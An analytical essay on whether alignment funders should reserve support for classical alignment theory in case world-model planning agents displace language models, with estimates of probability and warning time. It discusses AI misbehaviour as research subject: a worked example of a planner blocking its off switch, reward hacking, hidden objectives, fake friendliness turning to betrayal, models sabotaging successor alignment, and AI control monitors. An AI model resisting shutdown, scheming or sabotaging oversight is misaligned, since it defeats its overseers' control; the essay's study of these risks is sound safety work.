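# How much classical alignment theory to keep in reserve in case planning agents displace language models

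## Language models, planning agents and the theory written for explicit optimisers

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. From about 2012 to 2020, much of the technical research on it concerned what a hypothetical agent with a stated objective would do if it became very capable. Most technical alignment research now studies language models, because the most capable AI systems are language models. The older work, classical alignment theory for short, has lost most of its audience.

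Classical alignment theory could matter again if the design of the leading systems changed. One candidate to replace language models is the planning agent, which uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and takes the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Funders of alignment research therefore have to decide how much work on the older theory to keep supporting in case that happens. Their decision depends first on how language models and planning agents each produce their actions.

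### How a language-model agent comes to act

A language-model agent starts as a neural network that developers train to predict text. As Dawid and LeCun (2023) describe in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, the network gives a probability for every word in a dictionary, and the system adds the most probable one to the text. In practice, developers often let it draw at random from the likelier words. The network then predicts the next word from the extended text. This training stage, called pretraining, produces a network that can continue almost any document, a scam letter about as readily as a physics lecture.

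Developers then narrow it by fine-tuning the network on examples of the conduct they want, so that the helpful answer becomes the usual continuation. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network makes complete attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) calls reinforcement learning a key component for taking language models beyond what their pretraining data demonstrate. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

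Tools let the network act through the text it writes. A surrounding program checks that text for commands in an agreed format, such as an instruction to run code or open a page. When it finds one, it executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the network continues from there.

The goal of a language-model agent is surprisingly hard to locate. The user's instruction is one more piece of text. The reward was used in training, and the deployed system, a set of weights with certain tendencies, normally neither stores nor computes it. The agent may write out several options and compare them before it acts, which is planning in a loose sense, but it has no separate part that scores predicted outcomes with a fixed function and returns the best. The essay *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* counts this among the lucky features of language models, which it describes as "pointed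 at the goal rather than having it defined".

### One planning cycle

In a planning agent the goal has an address. The system contains an encoder, a world model f, a cost function C and a search procedure, and it acts by running them in a fixed order:

1. The encoder turns the current observation, say a camera image, into a latent state z(t), a vector of learned features.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state from the present one and a candidate action a(t): z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t)). Feeding each prediction back into f gives an imagined future for a whole sequence of actions, up to a horizon of H steps.
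3. The cost function scores the imagined states. The search looks for the sequence a(t), …, a(t+H−1) that minimises the summed cost C(z(t+1)) + C(z(t+2)) + … + C(z(t+H)).
4. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence it found and discards the rest.
5. It takes a new observation and plans again.

Engineers call this scheme model-predictive control and have used it for decades with hand-written models. Errors in f accumulate as predictions extend further ahead, so planning again after each action limits their effect.

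In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a small planning agent of this kind. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and completes a plan in under a second. The user gives it a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a goal state z_g. The cost is the squared distance between z_g and the last predicted state, so only the final term of the sum counts. If developers train the world model only for accurate predictions, the encoder can map every image to the same vector, which is trivially easy to predict. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second training term that spreads the latent states into a bell-shaped distribution. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers in z represent.

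The search in step 3 is approximate. A common choice is the cross-entropy method, which draws candidate sequences at random, keeps the best-scoring ones, and draws the next batch from near them. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) samples 300 sequences per round and keeps 30. The horizon is five steps, and the agent repeats each action five times, so one plan covers 25 environment steps.

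The same cycle runs on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model trained on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, on top of an encoder already trained on general video. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, with ten trials per object in each laboratory. People supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. The planner took 16 seconds per action while looking only one action ahead. The developers say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In their plot of one reaching task, the correct move was 0.1 units along one axis but the predicted cost was lowest at about 0.05, so the agent was minimising something slightly different from the real distance to the goal.

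### The reference design and its main variant

These planners implement part of a larger proposal that Yann LeCun set out in 2022 in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". That proposal is the reference design for a planning agent in what follows. In Dawid and LeCun's summary, a perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes action sequences, a world model predicts their results and a cost module scores them. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task.

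The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, modelled on basic needs such as pain and hunger, and training cannot change it. The critic is a trainable network that predicts the future intrinsic cost. Dawid and LeCun compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people. So even in the reference design, a person writes only part of the objective, and an agent that plans H steps ahead relies on a learned estimate of the cost after that.

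Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate, without acting, how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. Dawid and LeCun see this as the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to try actions to learn their results. They also wanted a hierarchy of world models, with coarse plans over long periods and detailed ones over short periods. Maes and colleagues still list hierarchy as future work, and their agent has neither an intrinsic cost nor a critic.

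Part of the case for the design is weaker than it was. Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that most machine-learning systems of the day could not reason or plan. By early 2026, the second International AI Safety Report recorded that leading general-purpose systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. This weakens their criticism of existing systems more than it weakens the design itself, which could still turn out better at acting in the physical world.

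The main variant is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and its best-known example is Dreamer, by Hafner and colleagues. Dreamer also learns a world model, which here predicts rewards (costs with the sign reversed) as well, but it uses the model to train an actor network. The actor chooses actions inside imagined futures 16 steps long, a critic network estimates the reward still to come after those steps, and the training procedure adjusts the actor towards choices that lead to more reward. When Dreamer acts in its actual environment, it draws an action from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. With one set of settings, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data.

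This difference complicates alignment, because Dreamer is trained on an explicit reward but acts through a network with learned tendencies, much as a language-model agent does. Agents that combine planning with a learned policy are also likely. *V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy in imagination to give the planner a good first guess, which would cut the time per action. A future planning agent could therefore range from one that runs a full search at every step to one that acts on trained habit.

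### Three bodies of theory

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and self-modification are, however the machine is built. A typical problem is that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and able to alter itself, while textbook decision theory places the agent outside it. Researchers also ask whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would keep its goals, how it should hold beliefs about a successor more capable than itself, and what it should choose when others can predict its choice. They have mostly produced definitions, theorems and precise statements of unsolved problems.

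Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, changes to its goals and shutdown. It needs study because the planning cycle does not produce it. For example, a robot might have a cost of 1 for every step that a cup is off its shelf, over a horizon of ten steps. Undisturbed, it shelves the cup after four steps, for a total cost of 4. If its world model predicts that an operator will switch it off at step three, the cup stays off the shelf and the predicted total rises to 10. A plan that first spends two steps blocking the switch has a total cost of 6, so the search returns that plan, even though the switch is not part of the cost function. Researchers look for objectives, or ways of changing objectives, that give the agent nothing to gain from either blocking the switch or pressing it.

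An impact measure penalises an agent for changing its environment more than its task requires. The designer adds a term λ·D to the function the agent minimises. D measures the difference between the future the agent expects to bring about and a baseline, such as the future in which it does nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The designer hopes the robot will then leave the vase beside the cup standing, even if the instructions didn't mention it. The hard parts are choosing the baseline and defining D so that it captures the changes people care about.

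All three areas mostly state their problems in terms of a set of states, a rule for how actions change them, an objective, and an agent that picks the best action. A planning agent has a component for each of these, which are z, f, C and the search. An engineer can quickly add the side-effect penalty λ·D to C in a working planner, and can compute the do-nothing baseline by running f with no action. A language-model agent has no C to add the penalty to. Developers could penalise side effects in the training reward, but the trained network may not avoid them in new situations, and a theorem about the minimiser of a cost has little bearing on a network that doesn't minimise a cost when it acts.

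The theory applies more directly to planning agents than to language models, but that is about all the comparison supports. Today's small planners search only a few hundred sequences a round, over short horizons, using a slightly inaccurate world model. Language models may not stay outside the theory either, since enough reinforcement learning might produce an agent that behaves as though it had a fixed objective.

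### The decision and four questions

Alignment research takes years and has a limited budget, and nobody knows which design will matter most. Displacement here means that planning agents, rather than language-model agents, become the systems whose alignment matters most. The reserve is the share of money and researchers kept on work that is valuable mainly in that case. Its size also depends on the transfer rate and on timing. The transfer rate is the value that a unit of language-model research would have in a world of planning agents, as a fraction of the value of a unit aimed at planning agents from the start. If it is close to 1, a reserve adds very little. Warning time runs from a recognisable sign of displacement to the arrival of dangerous planning agents, and lead time is the minimum time a line of research needs to become usable, regardless of spending. If the warning time is three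 years, work with a lead time of one year can wait for the sign, but work with a lead time of eight years has to start before it.

Classical alignment theory is too mixed to keep or drop as a whole, so we have to ask the same four questions about each result.

1. Does it need an explicit objective? A result that does applies to a planner with a cost function, less clearly to the trained actor in Dreamer, and perhaps not at all to a language-model agent. A result that does not need one may be worth having under either design. Ordinary alignment budgets can then pay for it, and it has no claim on the reserve.

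2. Does it need a known state space or exact optimisation? Many classical proofs run over a finite list of states that the designer can name, and assume that the agent finds the true optimum. The latent state in LeWorldModel is a list of 192 numbers without labels. Maes and colleagues could read the position of a block from it with a simple linear formula (correlation 0.986) and the block's angle less well (0.902), so the information is partly recoverable, at least in a toy world with one block. Some theorems will hold approximately under such conditions and some will simply fail, and somebody has to work out which.

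3. Can it be tested on small planning agents today? The hardware is cheap enough for a student project. Short horizons are the larger difficulty. A planner that looks 25 environment steps ahead will not block an off switch for the sake of a benefit at step 200, and its good behaviour would be no evidence of corrigibility. A useful test has to put the temptation inside the horizon.

4. How long is its lead time? More money lets people run more experiments side by side. It does much less for a proof that is waiting on the right definition, or for the years a newcomer needs to learn the field. Where the answer is long and the work is specific to planning agents, waiting for the warning means starting too late.

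## How likely displacement is and how much warning it would give

If planning agents are very unlikely to overtake language models, or if everyone would have a decade's warning, there is little reason to start slow research on them now. Nobody can estimate the likelihood or the warning time well, partly because people use "new paradigm" in AI to mean at least three different changes, and classical alignment theory would matter more after some than others.

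### Replacement, extension and succession

In the replacement scenario, planning agents developed separately from language models overtake them. Developers train these agents on video, sensor data or the agents' own experience, and text prediction contributes little. Classical theory is most relevant in this scenario, because the most important systems would then have an explicit cost function and search over plans.

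In extension, developers keep the language model and add what it lacks, such as lasting memory, learning after release and better control over long plans. Coding agents already have rough versions of these. They keep notes between sessions and lists of subgoals, and some pass risky actions to a second copy of the model for review. Extension may well be the most likely of the three changes, since it builds on products that already earn money. It leaves most of the classical theory about as relevant as it is now, because the agent still acts through trained tendencies. The exception is a hybrid in which a language model proposes actions, a world model predicts their results and a fixed function chooses among them. This hybrid is a planning agent in the sense used here, even if most of its parts began as a language model.

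In succession, language models do the research that produces the next design, which may or may not be a planner. If it is, classical theory matters as much as it does after replacement, and there may be much less time to apply it.

### The case for displacement

In October 2026, LeCun said that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world is far less predictable (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). As evidence, he cites the gap in robotics, where no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. In July, he called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

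The concession about coding and mathematics matters here because AI research consists largely of both, as does much of hacking. A language-model agent could therefore become very dangerous without learning to do physical tasks. If LeCun is right about robots and wrong about everything else, planning agents would run the robots in factories and homes. That would not count as displacement, because language models would remain the systems whose alignment matters most.

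In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, expects language models never to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out ambitious projects with no human help, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. He thinks a different and fairly simple learning algorithm can do this, and offers the human brain as proof that one exists. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, changed little between chimpanzees and people, and then produced farming, science and rockets without further modification.

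He also argues that language models would stall because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not obviously beyond it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on no grammatical text would not. The system he expects, which he calls brain-like AGI, would be closer to AlphaZero, the program that learned board games by playing against itself. This system would start from nothing, reach human understanding and then continue past it.

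Byrnes estimates that brain-like AGI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away from 2025 and adds that nobody knows. He says he believes language models will stall, but he doesn't defend that belief in the essay. The brain proves that a better algorithm is possible, but we can't infer from it when anyone will find one or whether language models will reach the same capabilities first with a worse one. Brain-like AGI also differs from LeCun's design, although much of the classical theory would apply to brain-like AGI if it planned with a learned model to maximise a reward.

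In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker support for displacement than it looks, because a respondent who expects language models with better memory to reach AGI could give the same answer as LeCun. The survey is also more than a year old.

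### What the money has bought so far

LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The company was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. AMI Labs' website describes the planning cycle almost exactly, with world models that predict the consequences of actions and are used to plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails".

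So far AMI has shown a team, a budget and a research direction. At a conference panel in September 2026, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still in a research phase and would talk about its work when it was ready. He later said it planned no public announcements of products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. The company has started work in manufacturing and biomedicine. Outsiders can't tell from any of this whether its design works at scale.

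The published evidence comes mostly from preprints on small tasks. Four tasks recur: moving a dot between two rooms, bringing the tip of a jointed arm to a target, pushing a T-shaped block into place and moving a cube with a robot arm. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that succeeded in 82% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and averaged about 91%. In September, *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 100% on the two rooms, 98% on the block and 87% on the cube. By November, *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had reported an average of 96.5% across the four tasks, with planning 2.4 times as fast as a rival method. Test conditions differ between papers, so these numbers don't form a clean trend, but they show that the tasks have little room left for improvement.

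Zhang and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, in which conditions change during the attempt and differ from those in training. Their planner's success rate there was 73.8%, which leaves more room for improvement than on easier tests.

Robot arms have improved faster. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) could place a cup or a box in most attempts. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) uses a different and apparently harder set of arm tasks, on which the newer V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 35.2% of the time. Replacing its predictor raised that to 58.3%. A planner that also represented the scene as separate objects reached 86.1%, given only a picture as its goal and at most 100 planning cycles per attempt.

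Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku address a more basic weakness in a preprint of November 2026. They prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened lacks the information to work out what would have happened under a different action, however much data it has. If an unseen current pushes a boat off course, for example, the model cannot work out where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current, so a planner using it cannot tell a bad decision from bad luck. Their remedy combines the observed outcome with the model's predictions for other actions, and needs no retraining. In four physics simulators, it raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from between 38% and 46% to between 86% and 96%, according to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026). The method depends on certain physical and mathematical conditions, and the work had not yet been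 peer reviewed.

Planners are therefore improving quickly, but only on a narrow range of tasks. None of these systems writes software, runs a business or plans days ahead. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's own circle had found current world models brittle.

Investment in "world models" is an even poorer guide to progress on planning agents, because the term covers so many kinds of system. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The California company Odyssey raised $310 million in June 2026 for a model that simulates interactive environments. To control a robot, Odyssey has to attach a separate controller that turns the model's predictions into commands, as Inc. Russia explains. PAN 2, an open model from a university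 in Abu Dhabi, predicts, as video, the result of an action the user describes in words. Its developers want agents to plan with it, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), but a simulator supplies only the world model f, and a planning agent also needs a cost function and a search.

### The case against displacement

Language models haven't stalled, as their Mathematical Olympiad results show, and even LeCun no longer disputes their strength in mathematics and coding. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) observes that they still seem to improve with scale. He argues that as long as they do, the leading laboratories don't need a new design and won't risk pursuing one.

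Language model developers also have far more money. Investors are committing trillions of dollars to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), and AMI's first round was less than a thousandth of that. The money pays for many attempts to fix language models' weaknesses, and each fix that works removes a reason to switch, though money alone doesn't determine which algorithm is better.

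Useful new ideas can also end up inside language models. Alexander's own list of landmarks on the way to modern systems includes chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024), both of which made language models stronger. A good world model could likewise become a tool that a language-model agent calls to predict what a robot arm will do. In a long comment on Byrnes's essay, one critic similarly expects early, weak versions of a new design to be used together with language models and to blend into existing trends.

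Byrnes admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also doubts that language models would discover the new design on their own, and puts them in the same class as earlier programming tools. That comparison already looked weak in 2025, when he polled his followers on X and most called language models a bigger help to programming than the editing software programmers had relied on for decades.

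Improvements in language models make displacement less likely, but they also reduce the warning it would give. Byrnes notes that a new design will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something language models can't. A promising rival can therefore look irrelevant for longer as language models improve.

### How long does a leading design last?

Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive without judging any particular technology. He is arguing against the idea that AGI must be far off if it needs a new design. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so his median estimate for an equally large advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen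 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

These figures follow from a short calculation. Suppose a design leads for L years in total and has led for T years so far. If today is a random moment in its reign, the fraction T/L is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The design lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T+t). The chance of that is

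P(still leading after t more years) = T/(T+t).

With T = 9 and t = 3, this gives 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of replacement. The same formula gives the transformer a 10% chance of leading for another 81 years. A long tail is expected from a rule that uses only age.

The result depends heavily on when we start the clock. Here is the formula applied to four landmarks from Alexander's list, as of 2026:

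| Clock starts with | Age in years | Years until a 25% chance of replacement | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 24% | 38% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3.0 | 36% | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 | 56% | 71% |
| Long reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 71% | 83% |

We want to know how long text-trained networks have been the leading kind of AI, and none of these rows measures exactly that. A planning agent could use a transformer as its world model, in which case the transformer would survive displacement. The bottom two rows give the ages of improvements to language models, and the next such improvement would probably be another extension. By Byrnes's account, large language models did not yet exist in 2018, so text-trained networks have led for at most eight years, and the transformer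 row is close enough to that.

The assumption of a random moment is harder to defend. People are asking about the end of language models now because billion-dollar companies have just formed to replace them, which might mean that we are late in the reign. But the models are still improving, and designs near the end of their reign usually aren't. Once we know such things, age alone is no longer the best evidence. We also can't test the rule against the list of landmarks, because the list is short and Alexander drew it up in hindsight.

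Alexander argues that even if the easy discoveries have run out, advances should keep coming at a roughly constant rate, because fields usually gain researchers as they mature and AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate. This seems reasonable, but his claim that laboratories will change course only when scaling fails is a bigger problem for the calculation. If it is true, the date of replacement depends on when language models stop improving, which is hard to predict from their age. A successor could be invented and go unused for years while language models continue to improve. LeCun published his design in 2022, so a successor may already have gone unused for four years.

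Finally, the formula gives the probability that any kind of system replaces language models. To get the probability for planning agents, we have to multiply by the chance that the successor plans with an explicit cost function, since not every plausible successor does.

### How short the warning could be

Byrnes expects almost no warning. He thinks it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years, to turn a design that looks irrelevant into superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models need millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap.

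He starts counting when a design stops looking irrelevant, which is later than it sounds. By then, many people believe the design leads to AGI very soon, people use it widely for intellectual work, or it visibly helps with something like AI research. Success in a niche of robotics would not count. He believes most of the difficulty comes before that point, because a system that cannot copy human text has to learn to understand the world before it can do anything impressive. The methods that get it that far should then take it further with little extra work. He expects training runs to take a couple of weeks on perhaps ten ordinary AI chips, and he doesn't rule out a single run passing both thresholds within the same week.

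A critic in the essay's comments disagrees with almost every step. The critic expects developers to have a partial version of the algorithm first, and to add imitation of human text to get results earlier. The partial version will waste computation, so it will work on a huge cluster long before it works on a few chips. The critic expects somebody to have used a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic's example is Go, where programs spent years within the human range, and even AlphaZero's method probably needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

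How much delay a 300-fold increase in hardware causes depends on how much the first competent planner uses. If it runs on ten chips, the increase requires 3,000, which a large laboratory could assign to the project in an afternoon. If it already fills the largest data centre in the world, the increase requires years of construction. We can't tell from today's planners which case is more likely, because although they train on very little hardware, as Byrnes would predict, they are nowhere near competent in his sense.

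If language models stall, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try existing proposals, and then progress resumes from where it stopped. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT suggest a longer warning, but he points out that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

### Signs to watch for, and a range

A funder can choose how early a sign to act on. Earlier signs leave more time and produce more false alarms. In rough order of appearance, the useful ones are:

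1. Planners succeed at tasks that need hundreds or thousands of dependent steps without a person supplying pictures of the intermediate stages. This would mean that somebody had found a way around the build-up of prediction errors.
2. A planner's success rises predictably as developers increase its training computation a hundredfold or more. World Labs claims that Atlas improves with computation, but that concerns generating and reconstructing scenes.
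3. One planner handles new environments and new kinds of task almost as well as familiar ones. The drop from 96.5% to 73.8% in *Fast-JEPA* suggests that this is still some way off, even for simple tasks.
4. A leading laboratory moves a large share of its training computation from language models to planners, or several laboratories find that additional scale no longer improves their language models.
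5. People start to use planners for intellectual work that language models can't do. This is roughly Byrnes's threshold, and by then most of the warning may have gone.

As of November 2026, public evidence shows none of the five, and it may not show them promptly if they occur. World-model companies are secretive, and Cadena 3 describes a market in which a visible success would attract competitors. If a group that used to publish freely abruptly stopped, that would also be worth noticing.

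A rough calculation puts the chance that planning agents displace language models by 2036 at 5% to 25%. The deep learning and transformer rows of the table give a 38% to 53% chance that something replaces the leading design within ten years. If the successor has a 25% to 50% chance of being a planning agent, the chance of displacement is about 10% to 26%. The low end should be reduced, perhaps by half, because language models may become powerful enough to determine how AI turns out before any successor is ready. The inputs are judgements. Someone who accepts Byrnes's argument in full would go well above 25%, and someone who expects every good idea to be incorporated into language models would go below 5%.

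A funder who acts on the first three signs can reasonably plan for one to three years of warning. This is shorter than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT because the computing power is already in place. It is longer than Byrnes's central expectation because these signs should come before his threshold. A funder who waits for the fifth sign should expect zero to two years.

The arguments that make displacement most likely also imply the shortest warning, because they depend on a simple algorithm that needs little computation. If displacement happens because Byrnes is right about such an algorithm, it will probably come with only months of notice, so a funder shouldn't combine the high end of the probability range with the long end of the warning range.

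## What language-model alignment research would carry over

If planning agents arrive with only a year or two of warning, most of the alignment research available then will be about language models. People who expect much of it to carry over argue that researchers can apply the same methods to the new systems (direct transfer) and that well-aligned language models can help people build and supervise those systems (indirect transfer). Their case assumes that the first dangerous planners will be at least as capable as today's language models but not vastly more so, and that developers can train them to do specific things.

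### Direct transfer

Behavioural evaluations, and the software that runs them, should work without changes on a planner that takes instructions in English. To test whether a system will help with a cyberattack, or behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, an evaluator needs only its inputs and outputs. The same tests wouldn't run on LeWorldModel, which takes a picture of the goal and returns movements. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, questions a model through long simulated conversations, so it can't audit a system that can't converse. The list of behaviours worth testing and the tricks for making a test look real would still carry over, but someone would have to rebuild each scenario as an environment in which the planner can act.

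Interpretability research tries to work out what a network represents from its activations, the numbers that its layers compute. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. For a vector of activations x, the encoder computes

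f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where training sets W, b and c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f(x) has many more entries than x, but almost all of them are zero, and a decoder has to rebuild x from the few that remain. With luck, each entry then stands for one concept. Nothing in the formula refers to text, so anyone could fit a sparse autoencoder to a planner's latent states today.

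There are some reasons to expect sparse autoencoders to be useful on planners. A general-purpose system needs only a little of what it knows for any one task, so a sparse description should suit it whatever its design. Different networks that learn about the same world may also arrive at similar representations. If they do, researchers could translate a planner's latent states into those of a language model and read them with existing tools. That would be very valuable, but the similarity is still a hypothesis. Improvements to sparse autoencoders are more likely to carry over. For example, a fix that stops them from understating how strongly a concept is present should work for planners too.

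Honesty training rewards a model for truthful reports, such as admitting at the end of a task that it cheated. It could plausibly work on other designs, if they can report anything. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* describes it as lucky that language models learned to talk and absorbed human values long before they were capable of taking over. A planner may become dangerous before it can talk. Developers could attach a second network that describes the planner's intentions in words, but they would then be training the second network to be honest about the first, which is a harder problem than honesty training addresses.

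Researchers could also repeat experiments on deliberately misaligned models. In one type, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In another, a team trains a model on tasks with a faulty scoring program, which the model learns to exploit, and checks whether it then misbehaves elsewhere. The same questions would apply to planning agents, even if the answers were different, and language-model coding agents could do much of the work of repeating the experiments. Some details would change, though. For example, researchers can read a planner's hand-written cost function, so a team would have to hide an objective in the critic or distort the world model.

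Even supporters of this argument concede that some research won't carry over. Work on chain-of-thought applies only to systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. Planners might also generalise differently from language models. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models could have no predictive value for a planner, and misbehaviour that researchers deliberately train into a planner might bear little resemblance to accidental misbehaviour. Planners may also be better at recognising tests. Nobody can say in advance how serious these problems will be.

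### Indirect transfer

Language models will probably do much of the work of building whatever replaces them. If they are badly misaligned, they could sabotage efforts to align the successor or steer it towards their own goals. Besides not scheming (pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate), they need to try hard on research that people can't easily check and avoid claiming success too early. Research that makes language models more diligent and candid is therefore useful even if planning agents later replace them.

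Trusted language models could also watch over planners. Researchers who work on AI control design safeguards that should hold even if the AI is trying to get around them, such as a trusted model that reviews each action before the system executes it. Much of this work depends only on the AI being a program that runs on somebody else's computers, which will also be true of planners. The reviewer has to understand what it is reviewing, though, and a language model can read a planner's code or network traffic more easily than a sequence of joint angles.

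The same research may speed up displacement, because a better-behaved language model is a more useful assistant to people building planners. Supporters answer that nearly all alignment research carries this risk, which is true but doesn't reduce the risk. They also don't address opportunity cost. They show that language-model research keeps some of its value after displacement, but not that the next researcher should do it instead of something aimed at planners.

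### Why Byrnes thinks good behaviour won't transfer

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the follow-up to his essay on warning time, Byrnes argues that language models behave well for a reason that future systems will lack. A language model acts by writing what it predicts a person would write, so learning to predict people directly makes it behave like them. He thinks brains don't work this way, and that the systems he expects wouldn't either.

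His example is a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody objects to it, but would learn nothing about what to want. In the same way, a planning agent that watches a million hours of people being kind would get a more accurate world model f, but its cost function C would not change. It could predict kindness very well and use those predictions to manipulate people.

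Byrnes attributes 99% of a current language model's competence to imitation. In his invented example, a model's chance of answering a hard mathematical problem correctly is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings in that chance, or 95%, which supports his general point. But the other eight doublings make the right answer 300 times as likely, so a small amount of later training can make rare behaviour, including bad behaviour, common.

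He accepts this as part of his case. He divides what a pretrained model does into sincere friendliness, fake friendliness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and rambling. Human text contains far more sincere friendliness than fake. Training on human ratings removes most of the rudeness and rambling, but raters can't tell sincere friendliness from fake, so the ratio between them stays about the same. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever succeeds, which favours the fake kind. An agent trained only on reward or cost would lack sincere friendliness from the start, unless its designers found a reward function that produces it.

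Byrnes also expects a failure that worried researchers in the 2010s to return, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its objective but not its intent. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Language models mostly interpret requests sensibly because people do, but a program that computes a reward has no common sense. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, he applies the argument to both model-based planning and reinforcement learning, since both search for the actions that best achieve an objective. He also says in it that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem.

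He has three objections to using AI systems to oversee stronger ones. First, he thinks today's language models are trustworthy enough for the job but not competent enough to make a huge difference. Second, a supervisor that learns enough to follow a stronger system's new ideas may have its own goals changed by them. Third, spot checks work badly on an agent that never stops learning. If the agent has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned. The remark about competence dates from 2025 and is probably the most outdated of the three. The objection to spot checks applies only to planners that keep learning while in use, which LeWorldModel doesn't.

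### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, replied that training on human feedback, interpretability and control seem to transfer straightforwardly. He also expects developers to build language models into any powerful future system like MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

The disagreement is partly about whether "transfer" refers to a method or to its results. A developer can certainly collect human ratings of a planner's behaviour and train a cost function on them. But in language models this training often maximises

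rating − β × (distance from the pretrained model),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Byrnes argues that the second term does much of the work. Without it, the model finds outputs that the learned rating system likes and people don't, such as one word repeated endlessly. A planner trained from scratch has no pretrained behaviour to stay close to. The ratings would have to shape everything it does, and every error in them would matter more. In Greenblatt's hybrid there is a pretrained model to stay close to, at least at first. A large part of the dispute therefore comes down to how much language model the planner contains.

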